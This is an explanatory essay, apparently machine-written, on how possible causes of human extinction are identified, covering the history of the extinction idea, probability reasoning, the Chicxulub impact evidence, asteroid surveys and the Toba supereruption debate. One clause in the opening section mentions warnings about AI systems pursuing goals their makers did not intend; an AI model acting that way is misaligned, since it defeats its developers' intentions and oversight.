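# How possible causes of human extinction are identified: discovery, calculation and argument

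## What counts as an extinction mechanism and how one is found

Human extinction is the end of the human species, either because everyone dies or because those who remain cannot have children. Nobody has observed it, so every claim about what could cause it is partly an inference, and researchers have made these inferences in very different ways. Geologists learned of asteroid impacts and supereruptions (the largest volcanic eruptions) from rock, ash and ice. Climate scientists used calculations to predict nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities could bring, and physicists used them to reject the accidents that some people feared bombs and particle accelerators could cause. People have also warned about things that did not yet exist, such as self-replicating nanomachines, mirror bacteria (whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary life) and AI systems that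 pursue goals their makers did not intend.

An extinction mechanism is a causal chain by which some event or technology could kill all humans or stop them reproducing. Historians of the subject also call it a "kill mechanism". Each step in the chain, from the triggering event to extinction, needs its own evidence. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) writes in *Extinction of the human species* that such a chain must eliminate virtually everyone across all the environments people inhabit and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce, despite whatever people learn and try in response.

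A global catastrophe is serious harm to people worldwide, which may fall far short of extinction. The term has no single threshold. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one proposal of 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and another of the deaths of a tenth of the world's population, which today is roughly 800 million people. A disaster could pass either threshold and leave more than seven billion people alive. Much of the literature is instead about existential risk, a wider category that includes both extinction and a permanent collapse with survivors.

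### Possible, fatal to everyone, likely

Whether a mechanism is possible, whether it would kill everyone and how likely it is are separate questions, but writers often treat them as one. Infectious disease shows why they should be kept separate. It contributed to 3.7 per cent of the species extinctions known from 1500 to 2008, according to figures that ÓhÉigeartaigh collects, and by one estimate the epidemics that Europeans carried to the Americas killed 90 per cent of the indigenous population. Yet ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible work that describes a plausible route from a natural pandemic to human extinction, since the disease would have to reach nearly everybody and kill or sterilise nearly everybody it reached.

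The ageing Sun is growing brighter and will make the Earth uninhabitable for animals within several billion years. Few people dispute the physics, or the result for anyone still here, but the brightening poses no danger in the next century. Emile Torres, who studies the history of the idea of extinction, makes the same distinction with an analogy in Salon's *We're all gonna die!* (2023): perhaps nothing in nature guarantees our survival, but people whose world has no cliffs have no reason to fear a fall.

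Likelihood depends on the whole chain. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, observe that global catastrophes tend to combine a precipitating event, a collapse that carries it around the world, and a failure to contain the damage. For an event without precedent, a researcher can estimate each link and multiply:

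P(extinction by this route) = P(trigger) × P(global spread, given the trigger) × P(failure to contain it, given the spread)

If each factor were one in ten, the product would be one in a thousand. The conditions ("given the trigger") matter because the links are seldom independent. For example, a war that fills the sky with smoke also wrecks the ports and railways that could have carried food. The formula also does not supply the probabilities. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the chance that experiments on altered influenza viruses would start a pandemic. Both used the same simple chain, a laboratory infection followed by a failure of biosecurity, but the results differed by a factor of more than ten million.

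### How extinction became thinkable

Some ancient Greeks believed that humanity would die out and later return. Xenophanes, born around 570 BC, knew of marine fossils on dry land and supposed that the Earth alternates between wet and dry ages, with each flood killing all humans before they eventually reappear. In the interview *Tom Moynihan on why prior generations missed some of the biggest priorities of all*, the historian Thomas Moynihan traces this confidence to the idea, held by thinkers such as Aristotle, that a thing is possible only if it sometimes happens. On that view, because humanity exists now, it must exist again after any extinction, however long the gap, so nobody could pose the question of an unprecedented and permanent end. Moynihan (2020), in *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction*, credits the Persian theologian Al-Ghazali, around 1100, with ways of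 treating possibility as logical coherence instead of past experience, and thinks all later work on risks without precedent depends on that step.

Extinction was a coherent idea, but it took evidence to show that a species could vanish. Fossils of unfamiliar creatures seemed to provide it, though the naturalist John Ray replied that the animals might still live in some unexplored part of the world, as Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk* recounts. Georges Cuvier, an anatomist in Paris, answered this objection with animals too big to overlook. The French had just taken elephant skulls from Ceylon and the Cape of Good Hope from a collection in the conquered Netherlands. Cuvier compared them in a paper of April 1796, which appears in English in Rudwick's *Georges Cuvier, Fossil Bones, and Geological Catastrophes*, and concluded that Asian and African elephants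 were separate species. The mammoth, whose bones turned up in Siberia, had teeth and jaws that differed from those of living elephants. Writing the same year about the megatherium, an elephant-sized South American relative of the sloths, he explicitly argued that so remarkable an animal could scarcely have escaped naturalists if any were still alive.

Cuvier inferred that some catastrophe had destroyed an earlier world, though Rudwick points out that Cuvier gave no detailed argument for it. In the full version of 1799, Cuvier added that today's creatures might one day be destroyed and replaced too.

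The mammoth paper also weakened a rival account of the world's end. Georges Buffon had argued in 1778 that the Earth had begun hot, was still cooling and would eventually become uninhabitable. He took the "elephant" bones found in Siberia as evidence that the north had once been warm. If mammoths were a separate species, they could have been suited to the cold, and the bones no longer supported his argument.

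None of Cuvier's extinct animals was human, so people could still believe that humans were separate from other animals. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, credit Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) with ending that belief among scientists, who came to accept evolution as a fact about all life, including people. In 1863 William King proposed that bones from the Neander valley in Germany belonged to an extinct species of our own genus, *Homo*. Moynihan finds, however, that early evolutionary theory also encouraged faith in human adaptability and steady improvement, and that people worried more about degeneration than about dying out.

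By then physics had supplied a mechanism. The second law of thermodynamics implies that the energy available for work decreases as heat flows from warmer bodies to colder ones. William Thomson (1852), in *On a Universal Tendency in Nature to the Dissipation of Mechanical Energy*, started from the axiom that no inanimate process can extract work by cooling matter below the temperature of its coldest surroundings. It follows that friction, the conduction of heat and most absorption of light dissipate energy that cannot be fully recovered. Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, concluded without any fossil evidence that within a finite time the Earth must become "unfit for the habitation of man as at present constituted", unless something happens that the known laws forbid.

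Beard and Torres claim that scientists agreed on no other kill mechanism until the second half of the twentieth century. Torres gives the sequence in a Salon article. Earlier writers had imagined extinction by comets, sunspots or a falling Moon, with little or no evidence. Radioactive fallout became a credible threat in the 1950s, after the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo exploded with two and a half times the expected force and scattered particles around the globe. Asteroid impact came to be seen as a credible threat after 1980.

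Some entries in Moynihan's chronology fit poorly with this claim. In 1773 Joseph Lalande computed the likelihood of a comet striking the Earth, and in 1796 Pierre-Simon Laplace judged a collision improbable but noted that the chance accumulates over long periods. Both were serious astronomers, so the claim holds only if it is about agreement among scientists. Even then, agreement is a poor measure of evidence. Moynihan adds that from the 1830s scientists looked down on catastrophes as explanations, which hindered research into them for more than a century, so some of the long silence about natural mechanisms was due to scientific taste.

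### Four routes to a mechanism

The proposals differ in what their authors had to work with.

- Traces of past events: a crater, an ash layer or a bed of fossils gives a precedent, that is, a past event of the same kind, known from history or from the geological record.
- Model calculation: researchers compute the effects of an event nobody has observed from measured quantities and known laws.
- Exploratory engineering: a designer works out what a device not yet buildable could do, using only established physical law.
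- General argument: someone reasons from broad premises, such as how a capable agent would pursue almost any goal, to a dangerous result.

General arguments and exploratory engineering often yield only a possibility argument, which shows that an outcome is consistent with what we know but not how likely it is. Most cases draw on more than one route. For example, a crater proves that an asteroid struck, but estimating what the dust from such an impact would do to a modern harvest requires a model.

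### Two meanings of probability

A probability given for one of these risks can mean either of two things. In the frequentist sense, as Beard and colleagues describe it, it reflects how often an event has occurred in past observations. The researcher chooses a set of past cases, called a reference class, and divides the number of cases by the years they span. Five eruptions in a million years would give an annual probability of 1 in 200,000. People can read the same record differently, even though the method looks objective. One scientist, comparing two estimates for a repeat of the great geomagnetic storm of 1859, would say only that the probability lay "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly likely".

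In the Bayesian sense a probability is a degree of belief. A person begins with a prior, the belief held before the evidence comes in, and revises it by the theorem that bears Thomas Bayes's name:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here H is the hypothesis, E is the evidence, and the vertical bar means "given". This lets us assign a probability to something that has never happened, which we cannot do from a count of past cases without further assumptions.

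The drawback is that the result depends heavily on the prior. Suppose a person thinks it equally likely that a new technology carries a yearly chance of catastrophe of 1 in 1,000 or of 1 in 1,000,000, and eighty years then pass without a catastrophe. The chance of this is about 92 per cent at the higher rate and above 99.99 per cent at the lower, so belief in the higher rate drops only from 50 per cent to 48. Somebody who started at 10 per cent would end just above 9, and the two would still disagree about as much as before. Carl Sagan wanted apocalyptic predictions to meet a higher standard of evidence than other claims, but they are the claims for which evidence is scarcest.

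An observation selection effect complicates any attempt to use human survival to set an upper bound on extinction risk, meaning a value that the true probability should not exceed. The effect is a bias in evidence that arises because only surviving observers can collect it. If an event had wiped out our ancestors, nobody would be here to record it, so survivors will find no such event in their past whether the danger was small or great.

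### Why high-altitude particles dim the Sun for years

Asteroid impacts, supereruptions and nuclear winter share a mechanism in which particles high in the atmosphere block sunlight, the surface cools and crops fail. Whether the dimming lasts for weeks or years depends largely on how high the particles go.

Weather happens in the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, which is about 8 kilometres deep at the poles and 16 or more in the tropics. Air there generally gets colder with height. Warm air rises from the surface and cools, and its moisture condenses on floating particles to form cloud. Falling drops collect other particles, and rain or snow clears most smoke and fine dust within days or weeks.

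In the stratosphere above, ozone absorbs ultraviolet light and warms the air, so temperature tends to rise with height. Air that moves upward becomes colder and denser than the air around it and sinks back. The layer therefore mixes very little from top to bottom, and it is too dry for rain clouds. Particles smaller than a thousandth of a millimetre fall extremely slowly, and most leave only when the layer's slow circulation carries them down, which commonly takes a year or more. By then, winds have spread them around the globe. Black soot can last even longer because it absorbs sunlight, heats the air around it and rises with that air.

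Moynihan's chronology links the 1815 eruption of Mount Tambora to famine in China and Europe, but the eruption never endangered humanity as a whole. A larger injection of material into the atmosphere would do more harm. How much more depends on the mass of the material, the size of the particles and the fraction that rises too high for rain to wash it out. Researchers have to estimate these quantities separately for each case.

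### What to ask of each case

The cases can be compared by asking the same four questions about each: who proposed the mechanism and on what grounds, what evidence followed, what changed its standing, and which steps towards extinction are still inferred.

Thomson's prediction that the Earth will become uninhabitable still stands, although the mechanism his readers attached to it was wrong. He based the prediction on a general law, and scientists at first expected the end within tens of millions of years. Writers pictured a frozen planet, as H. G. Wells did in *The Time Machine* (1895). Physicists then discovered that nuclear reactions power the Sun, which delayed the expected end by billions of years. The Sun is also growing brighter, so the Earth will overheat long before it freezes. Human extinction is still a further inference, because no law of heat determines whether humans will be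 on Earth by then, or will have adapted or moved elsewhere.

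## Asteroid impact and the evidence in the rocks

In 1956 the zoologist M. W. de Laubenfels proposed that a giant meteorite had killed the dinosaurs with a flash of heat. He took the idea from Hermes, an asteroid about a kilometre wide that had passed close to the Earth within the previous twenty years. Smit (2012) recalls in *A Flashback on the Dawn of the Meteorite Impact/Extinction Theory* that de Laubenfels got the frequency about right, at two or three impacts by ten-kilometre bodies in the roughly 540 million years for which fossils are abundant. But he offered the idea "without a scrap of evidence", and it competed with disease, egg-eating predators, magnetic reversals and many other guesses. A flash of heat on land also could not explain why so much life in the sea died out at the same time.

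Researchers came close to finding the evidence twice in 1973. Harold Urey, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, urged geologists to look for tektites, beads of glass that form when an impact melts and scatters rock, at the boundaries between geological periods. He found none. At Stevns Klint, a sea cliff in Denmark, another team measured unusually high levels of chromium and nickel in the clay that marks the end of the Cretaceous period, 66 million years ago. They compared the clay with black shales, which form on seabeds without oxygen, but did not pursue the finding further.

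### An iridium reading that was far too high

Near Gubbio in Italy, the same boundary is a layer of clay about a centimetre thick between two beds of limestone. The limestone below the clay contains large foraminifera, single-celled organisms with chalky shells that floated in the surface waters, while the limestone above contains only tiny ones. The geologist Walter Alvarez and his father Luis, a physicist, wanted to know how long the clay had taken to settle, and they decided to work this out from the iridium in it. Most of the Earth's iridium probably sank into the core, so the crust contains very little, while meteorites contain much more. If meteoritic dust falls on the seabed at a steady rate, the amount of iridium in a layer indicates how long it took to form.

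The chemists Frank Asaro and Helen Michel irradiated samples with neutrons and identified the elements by the gamma rays they gave off. Alvarez, Alvarez and colleagues (1980), in *Extraterrestrial Cause for the Cretaceous-Tertiary Extinction*, reported that 27 of the 28 elements they measured rose and fell together across the boundary. The 28th, iridium, jumped about thirtyfold, to 9.1 parts per billion. It increased 160-fold in the Danish clay and about twentyfold in New Zealand.

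The team considered less dramatic explanations for the iridium. A change in ocean chemistry might have drawn it out of the water, but by their measurements the shallow Danish sea could have held at most about an eighteenth of the iridium in the clay. Currents might have swept away ordinary clay and left the meteoritic dust, but only if they ran at exactly the right speed in both Italy and Denmark at the time of the extinctions. The team thought both explanations unlikely but said they could not rule them out.

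They took a nearby supernova, the explosion of a star, more seriously. It should also have produced plutonium-244, which has a half-life of 80 million years. Any that the Earth contained when it formed has long since decayed, but about half of any that arrived with the iridium would remain. The team found none, although their method could have detected a tenth of the expected amount. They also found that the ratio of iridium's two stable isotopes matched that of ordinary iridium to within 1.5 per cent, whereas a single supernova could have changed it by as much as a factor of two. The iridium had therefore very probably come from inside the solar system.

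### From iridium to a diameter

If an asteroid delivered the iridium, its mass follows from three quantities:

M = s × A / f

Here s is the mass of iridium per square centimetre of the layer, A is the surface area of the Earth and f is the fraction of a meteorite's mass that is iridium. Alvarez and colleagues used 8 × 10⁻⁹ grams per square centimetre for s, from Gubbio, and 0.5 × 10⁻⁶ for f, from a class of meteorites whose composition is close to the solar system's average. They obtained 7.4 × 10¹⁶ grams. (The rounded values as printed give about 8.2 × 10¹⁶, a difference too small to matter.)

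That mass includes only the material that spread around the world. They estimated the fraction that rose high enough to spread that far from the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa, which threw up about 18 cubic kilometres of material and put about 4 cubic kilometres, or 0.22 of the total, into the stratosphere. Dividing the mass by 0.22 gave 3.4 × 10¹⁷ grams, or 340 billion tonnes. At a density of 2.2 grams per cubic centimetre, a sphere of that mass is 6.6 kilometres across.

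The Krakatoa fraction is the weakest number in the calculation. The team had no other figure to use, and warned that it could be seriously wrong because volcanic eruptions and asteroid impacts are very different explosions. But diameter grows only as the cube root of mass, so if the true fraction were ten times smaller, the asteroid would be about 14 kilometres wide instead of 6.6. The Danish clay, which had ten times as much iridium, also gave a diameter of 14 kilometres.

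They checked the asteroid's estimated diameter in three other ways. The mass of the clay gave 7.5 kilometres, assuming the clay had fallen out of the stratosphere. Counts of asteroids suggested that a body at least 10 kilometres wide hits the Earth about once in 100 million years. That is roughly the interval between the great extinctions, so they took 10 kilometres as another estimate, though this check is partly circular because it assumes that impacts caused the extinctions. Finally, they scaled up the dimming of sunlight after Krakatoa and found that about a thousand times as much dust would leave the sky darker than on a moonlit night. This is consistent with an asteroid of this size but does not fix its diameter. They settled on 10 kilometres, give or take 4.

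In New Mexico, the record of reversals in the Earth's magnetic field seemed to place the last dinosaurs later than the plankton that vanished at Gubbio. A single impact could not easily explain two separate extinctions, so the team also predicted that the gap would turn out to be an error.

### Other sites and a crater

Smit had been studying the same extinction at Caravaca in south-eastern Spain since 1975. In 1977 he sent a hundred samples for analysis, and the results showed extreme levels of nickel and chromium but no iridium. Two years later he read a magazine report of the Gubbio finding. His colleague Jan Hertogen then tested the Spanish clay with a more sensitive method and found iridium. Caravaca was an independent site, but the Gubbio report had prompted the second search.

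Smit's *The section of the Barranco del Gredero (Caravaca, SE Spain)* reports that the layer is three millimetres thick and that the number of foraminifera falls by more than a factor of ten exactly at that layer. The hundred metres of rock beneath it, which took over three million years to accumulate, show very little change. Later chemical work at Caravaca made an earthly source hard to defend. The ratio of chromium-53 to chromium-52 is the same throughout the Earth's crust and mantle, but the ratio in the layer is different and matches that of carbon-rich meteorites.

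Quartz provides some evidence of an impact that does not depend on chemistry. A violent shock wave leaves microscopic damage in quartz and can turn it into stishovite, a denser form. Smit (1990), in *Meteorite impact, extinctions and the Cretaceous-Tertiary Boundary*, considered both hard to explain by any kind of volcanism.

The impact hypothesis still lacked a crater. An expert whom the Alvarez group consulted had estimated it would be about 200 kilometres wide. The group doubted that anyone would find it, since the asteroid had probably hit the ocean and much of the seabed of that age had since slid beneath the continents. In 1991 Hildebrand, Penfield and colleagues, in *Chicxulub crater*, identified a buried circular structure 180 kilometres wide on Mexico's Yucatán Peninsula. They traced it from small variations in magnetism and gravity, and rock from oil wells showed marks of shock.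 Penfield had already proposed in 1981 that it was an impact crater.

The debris around the world fits an impact at Chicxulub. Schulte, Alegret and colleagues (2010), a panel of 41 researchers, reviewed more than 350 sites in *The Chicxulub Asteroid Impact and Mass Extinction at the Cretaceous-Paleogene Boundary*. They found impact deposits that can be 80 metres thick or more within 500 kilometres of the crater, layers of a few centimetres at intermediate distances, and 2 to 5 millimetres of clay beyond 5,000 kilometres. Grains of shocked quartz also become smaller and rarer with distance.

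### The case for the Indian volcanoes

The rival explanation was volcanism. Over about a million years on either side of the boundary, eruptions covered a large part of western India with the lava now known as the Deccan Traps. The eruptions released sulphur and carbon dioxide, which could have disrupted the climate. If volcanism caused the extinction, the impact might have been a coincidence.

Some geologists, among them Gerta Keller, argued that the Chicxulub impact happened too early to have caused the extinction. In north-eastern Mexico, thick sandy beds separate the glassy droplets thrown out by the impact from the iridium above. If the sand had accumulated slowly, the asteroid would have struck about 300,000 years before the extinction, and the iridium would have come from another source, perhaps a second impact.

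Schulte and colleagues concluded that the beds piled up very quickly when the impact set off tsunamis and underwater landslides. They found no sign that animals had colonised the seabed between one layer of sand and the next. The sand also contained shallow-water foraminifera, which could have lived there only if sea level had changed by more than 500 metres in an unrealistically short time. At another disputed site, in Texas, the supposed early impact layer had no droplets or shocked minerals and resembled volcanic ash.

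The timing also counts against the volcanic explanation. The main phase of eruptions began 400,000 to 600,000 years before the boundary, but the plankton at Caravaca show no decline until the boundary layer itself. The panel concluded that the impact triggered the extinction. Researchers still debate how much the eruptions added to the damage, but several kinds of evidence support the impact, its date and its link to the extinction, and all of them would have to be wrong to overturn these findings.

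### Darkness, cold or heat

Scientists are much less certain how the impact killed so many species. Alvarez and colleagues proposed that dust blocked the Sun for several years, stopping photosynthesis and starving the animals that depended on plants and algae. Before the iridium was discovered, participants in a 1976 workshop in Ottawa had discussed what would happen if sunlight were cut off. They considered supernovae, solar flares and volcanoes as causes, but not an impact. Scientists later applied impact-dust models to nuclear war. They have disagreed about which particles from the asteroid impact did the most harm, and whether darkness or heat killed first.

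The 2010 panel emphasised the sulphur released when the asteroid struck sulphate-rich rocks. Models suggested that the impact released at least 100 to 500 billion tonnes of it almost at once. The sulphur would have formed fine droplets in the air that could cool the surface by up to 10 °C for years or decades. The panel thought that rock dust alone was too scarce to cause such cooling, with only 0.01 to 0.1 billion tonnes in particles smaller than a thousandth of a millimetre.

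In 2020 Clay Tabor and colleagues published simulations in which soot from fires blocked more sunlight than either sulphur or dust. Three years later Cem Berk Senel and colleagues, in *Chicxulub impact winter sustained by fine silicate dust*, gave rock dust a much larger role. They measured grains from a boundary deposit in North Dakota and found many between 0.8 and 8 micrometres across, most of them too large to count in the panel's estimate. In their simulations this dust stayed in the air for up to 15 years and halted photosynthesis for about 620 days. Lopatka reports in *The dust that may have killed the dinosaurs* that Tabor called the study fascinating and pointed out that it conflicted with the earlier soot results. The models differ partly because researchers have to choose how much of each material to put into the atmosphere, and 66-million-year-old sediment gives only indirect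 evidence of the amounts.

Plankton fossils can be used to test whether the impact caused darkness. Gibbs, Bown and colleagues, in *Algal plankton turn to hunting to survive and recover*, found that the ability to eat prey helped algae to survive, as one would expect if there was too little light for photosynthesis. In May 2026 Ying, Monteiro and colleagues, in *Darkness and body size shaped end-Cretaceous marine extinction patterns*, simulated the impact in a model ocean containing 99 types of plankton. They treated a type as extinct when its total mass fell below that of one individual, so larger organisms reached the limit sooner. After the simulated impact, the average sea surface temperature fell from 26.4 °C to 12.3 °C within three years, and 78 per cent of the types disappeared.

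They then tested the causes separately. When they kept the light normal and let the water cool, most of the diversity survived except at high latitudes. When they kept the water warm and reduced the light, most of the extinctions still happened. The additional carbon dioxide had almost no effect. The pattern resembles the fossil record, in which small species and some high-latitude groups fared better. But the researchers took their estimate of the darkness from the 2023 study by Senel and colleagues, so their experiment supports darkness as the cause of the marine extinctions provided the sky was that dark. It does not show whether dust, soot or sulphur blocked the light. The model also omits any direct effect of acid water on plankton and their shells.

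Evidence of a long collapse is harder to find. Some studies of deep-sea fossils suggest only a modest fall in the food reaching the seabed. Ying and colleagues reply that the surviving plankton in their model bloomed again within years. They argue that sediment would blur so short a gap, because a typical sample averages over several thousand years. The model is therefore compatible with the record, but such sediments cannot easily confirm the collapse.

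Heat is again considered a serious possible cause of the extinctions on land, seventy years after de Laubenfels proposed it. The impact vaporised rock, and some of the vapour condensed into droplets that grew hot as they fell back through the atmosphere. Schulte and colleagues judged that the resulting heat could have injured animals but was too weak to set wood alight. In July 2026 Brandon Johnson of Purdue University and his colleagues added fine dust to the calculation. The dust trapped heat and radiated it downwards, which made the heating at the surface 3.5 times as intense as with the droplets alone. That would be enough to start forest fires and kill exposed animals within an hour or two.

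The American Geophysical Union's announcement of the study, *Chicxulub impact dust set the dinosaurs’ world on fire* (2026), also quotes the palaeontologist Alfio Alessandro Chiarenza, who was not involved in the research. He points out that nobody has yet found a worldwide record of wildfires, and that the best evidence comes from North America, fairly close to the crater. The heat and darkness theories are compatible, since the same dust could have trapped heat on the first day and blocked sunlight for years afterwards. People might survive an hour of intense heat by sheltering in a cellar, but they would need stored food to survive two years without harvests.

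### How surveys measured the danger

Evidence in the rocks shows that a large asteroid can cause a mass extinction, but a single event is weak evidence of how often such impacts happen. Astronomers can estimate the frequency by surveying asteroids. They photograph the sky repeatedly, look for points of light that move against the stars, and calculate each object's orbit from several observations. They estimate its size from its brightness, although a small, reflective asteroid can look as bright as a large, dark one.

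Astronomers can also estimate how many asteroids they have missed. If 95 of every 100 large asteroids that a telescope detects are already in the catalogue, the catalogue is about 95 per cent complete, after a correction for orbits that are hard to observe. They then combine the estimated total with the chance that a typical asteroid hits the Earth to estimate how often impacts occur.

In 1980 astronomers believed that about 700 asteroids wider than a kilometre crossed the Earth's orbit, and that each would take about 200 million years on average to hit the Earth, which implies one impact about every 290,000 years. The estimate rested on a small sample. In 1998 NASA set out to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids of that size within ten years, and surveys reached the target around 2010. By November 2025, according to the European Space Agency, astronomers had found 40,000 near-Earth asteroids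 of all sizes. *NEOMOD 3* (Nesvorný et al., 2024) estimated that about 830 near-Earth asteroids, discovered or not, are wider than a kilometre, give or take 60. Craters on the Moon provide a separate check on how often these asteroids strike.

The catalogue did more than improve the average. The philosopher Toby Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, put the long-run chance of an impact by an asteroid between one and ten kilometres wide at 1 in 6,000 per century. That corresponds to one about every 600,000 years. But surveys had already found some 95 per cent of these asteroids, and none of those was on course to hit the Earth in the next hundred years. The remaining danger comes from the 5 per cent still undiscovered:

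1/6,000 × 0.05 = 1/120,000

Ord put the long-run chance of an asteroid wider than ten kilometres hitting Earth at 1 in 1.5 million per century. He put the chance for the next century at less than 1 in 150 million, because surveys had found more than 99 per cent of asteroids that size. These are among the best-supported probabilities for any threat to humanity. The risk from comets is somewhat harder to estimate, because those that arrive from far beyond the planets spend most of their time too far away to see. Astronomers may have only months or a few years of warning.

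### Would people survive?

The figures above give only the chance of an impact. Telescopes cannot measure the chance that an impact would kill everybody. For asteroids wider than ten kilometres, this uncertainty hardly matters over the next century, because the risk of extinction would be below 1 in 150 million even if every such impact killed everybody. For asteroids between one and ten kilometres wide, it matters a great deal. If one such impact in a hundred led to extinction, the risk would be about 1 in 12 million, and if one in ten did, it would be about 1 in 1.2 million. Ord estimated the combined risk from asteroids and comets at about 1 in a million per century, but his estimate covered any permanent loss of humanity's prospects as well as extinction.

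According to a survey that Alvarez and colleagues cite, no land vertebrate heavier than about 25 kilograms is known to have survived the end of the Cretaceous. Adult humans weigh well over that, which is some reason for concern. But big animals were at a disadvantage mainly because they need more food, and humans can store grain, heat shelters and catch fish from boats, which those animals could not. If the world had four months' food in store when the harvests failed, that food would last a tenth of the population more than three years, longer than the 620 days without photosynthesis in the 2023 model. We cannot learn from the Cretaceous whether the food would reach those people or whether farming could resume in a colder climate, because these depend on transport, seed and social order.

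In *Humanity Extinction by Asteroid Impact* (2022), Jean-Marc Salotti argued that some people would survive even a repeat of Chicxulub, and that it would probably take an object around 100 kilometres wide to kill everyone. That is about ten times the diameter of the Chicxulub asteroid and a thousand times its volume. No asteroid that now crosses the Earth's orbit is close to that size. His conclusion is plausible because only a small fraction of eight billion people would have to find shelter and food. But it depends on judgements about how people would behave in conditions nobody has experienced.

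Seth Baum (2018), in *Uncertain Human Consequences in Asteroid Risk Analysis and the Global Catastrophe Threshold*, doubted the assumption in some analyses that a single diameter separates survivable impacts from global catastrophes. He considered such a threshold deeply uncertain and perhaps non-existent. He found that researchers had studied the physical and environmental effects of impacts in far more detail than what people would do afterwards. He also warned that a country might mistake the explosion of a small asteroid for a nuclear attack and retaliate, a danger those analyses had left out. Because of that risk, he suggested that policymakers pay attention to asteroids as small as one metre across.

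## Supereruptions and the disputed effect of Toba

About 74,000 years ago Toba, a volcano on the Indonesian island of Sumatra, produced the largest known eruption of the past 100,000 years. Humans were alive at the time, so researchers can look for its effects on them, which they cannot do for the Chicxulub impact. In the 1990s some researchers concluded that the eruption had almost wiped humanity out. Later evidence has made that look much less likely, though the eruption itself remains well established.

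### How geologists measure and recognise a supereruption

Volcanologists calculate the magnitude of an explosive eruption from the mass of material it throws out:

M = log₁₀(mass in kilograms) − 7

Each whole step in magnitude therefore means ten times as much material. A supereruption has a magnitude of 8 or more, which means at least 10¹⁵ kilograms, or a trillion tonnes. At a typical magma density of 2,500 kilograms per cubic metre, that is 400 cubic kilometres of molten rock. The 1815 eruption of Tambora, at about 20 cubic kilometres, works out at 6.7. *The global magnitude-frequency relationship for large explosive volcanic eruptions* (Rougier, Sparks and colleagues, 2018) lists Toba at 9.1, or about 13 trillion tonnes, and sets the upper limit for any explosive eruption at 9.3. Larger bodies of magma exist underground, but they are mostly crystals, and a single eruption could not draw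 out all the melt between the crystals.

Eruptions of magnitude 7 or more empty so much magma that the ground above collapses into a basin called a caldera. Toba's caldera now holds a lake. To estimate the erupted mass, geologists add up the material inside the caldera, the thick sheets left around it by flows of hot gas and ash, and the thin ash that fell much farther away. They can easily miss some of this material. When researchers included the material inside the caldera at Santorini in Greece, their estimate for its Bronze Age eruption rose from 60 cubic kilometres to about 80, and the magnitude from 7.1 to 7.3. Researchers found Toba's ash in north-central India, and later on the seabed from the Arabian Sea to the South China Sea.

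Eruptions also leave sulphur in polar ice. Sulphur dioxide that reaches the stratosphere turns into droplets of sulphuric acid (sulphate aerosol), and some of these fall on the ice sheets, where snow buries them. The largest volcanic sulphur peak in a 110,000-year ice core from Greenland lasts six or seven years and dates to about 71,000 years ago. Researchers attributed it to Toba, but rocks at the volcano were dated to about 73,500 years ago. Either the dating of the ice was slightly wrong or the sulphur came from another eruption. Estimates of the sulphur dioxide Toba put into the stratosphere range from 70 million to 6.6 billion tonnes (McGraw, DallaSanta and colleagues, 2024, *Severe Global Cooling After Volcanic Super-Eruptions?*). The mass of rock it erupted is much better known, but the sulphur has far more effect on the climate.

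### Two observations and a conjecture

Rampino and Self (1992), in *Volcanic winter and accelerated glaciation following the Toba super-eruption*, calculated what would happen if Toba had lifted a billion tonnes of fine ash, and as much sulphur gas, to heights of 27 to 37 kilometres. The dust would first cause a "volcanic winter", a short, sharp cooling of a region or perhaps a whole hemisphere. For a few years afterwards the hemisphere would be as much as 3 to 5 °C colder than normal. In *Climate-volcanism feedback and the Toba eruption of ∼74,000 years ago*, Rampino and Self (1993) estimated that summers in the far north would cool by 10 °C or more, which could have extended the snow and sea ice. They suggested that Toba sped up a move into a glacial period that was already under way, and that the changing climate might have helped to set off the eruption. If so, a cold period close to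 the date of Toba could be partly a cause of the eruption rather than an effect.

Meanwhile, geneticists were finding signs that the human population had once been very small. When a small population grows quickly, many lines of descent trace back to about the same time, which can be seen in the number of differences between two people's DNA. Harpending, Batzer and colleagues (1998), in *Genetic traces of ancient demography*, found this pattern in mitochondrial DNA, which people inherit from their mothers, and in the part of the Y chromosome that passes unmixed from father to son. The pattern indicated that the population had grown from only several thousand people, but the growth could be dated only to within tens of thousands of years.

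In 1998 Stanley Ambrose, an anthropologist at the University of Illinois, connected the two findings. Other researchers had attributed the population growth to more efficient stone tools, which they thought had spread from equatorial Africa. Ambrose proposed that Toba's volcanic winter had killed most people outside a few tropical refuges, and that the population recovered when the climate improved. The largest refuges would have been in equatorial Africa, which could also explain why Africans today are so genetically diverse.

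Geologists had observed the deposits, and geneticists had observed the pattern in the DNA. Ambrose conjectured that the eruption had caused the pattern, relying on a rough match in dates.

### Could a few cold years leave a mark on our genes?

In *The super-eruption of Toba, did it cause a human bottleneck?* (2003), Gathorne-Hardy and Harcourt-Smith argued that the dates were too imprecise to link the eruption to a bottleneck. Some of the studies they reviewed dated the human population's expansion to anywhere between 100,000 and 50,000 years ago, and another put the bottleneck as far back as two million years ago. They also argued that a volcanic disaster should make a large population crash and then recover, whereas the genetic data suggested a population that had been small for a long time before it grew. They knew of no mammal that had died out with Toba, although many species are less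 adaptable than humans. On the Mentawai Islands, only about 350 kilometres from the volcano, nine kinds of forest mammal found nowhere else, including monkeys and squirrels, had survived.

Ambrose, in *Did the super-eruption of Toba cause a human population bottleneck?* (2003), replied that the islands lay upwind. He pointed out that an eruption of similar size some 450 million years ago caused no mass extinction either, so nobody should expect one from Toba. This answers the objection, but it also makes Toba look less dangerous to species in general.

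He made a more important concession about time. A standard formula in population genetics gives the diversity that survives a bottleneck:

Hₜ = H₀ × (1 − 1/2N)ᵗ

Genetic diversity can be measured as the chance that two randomly chosen copies of a gene differ. In a population with 1,000 people breeding, diversity falls by 0.05 per cent in one generation and by about 24 per cent in 550 generations. With 100 people breeding, it falls by the same 24 per cent in 55 generations, so researchers cannot use the genetic data to distinguish a short, severe bottleneck from a longer, milder one.

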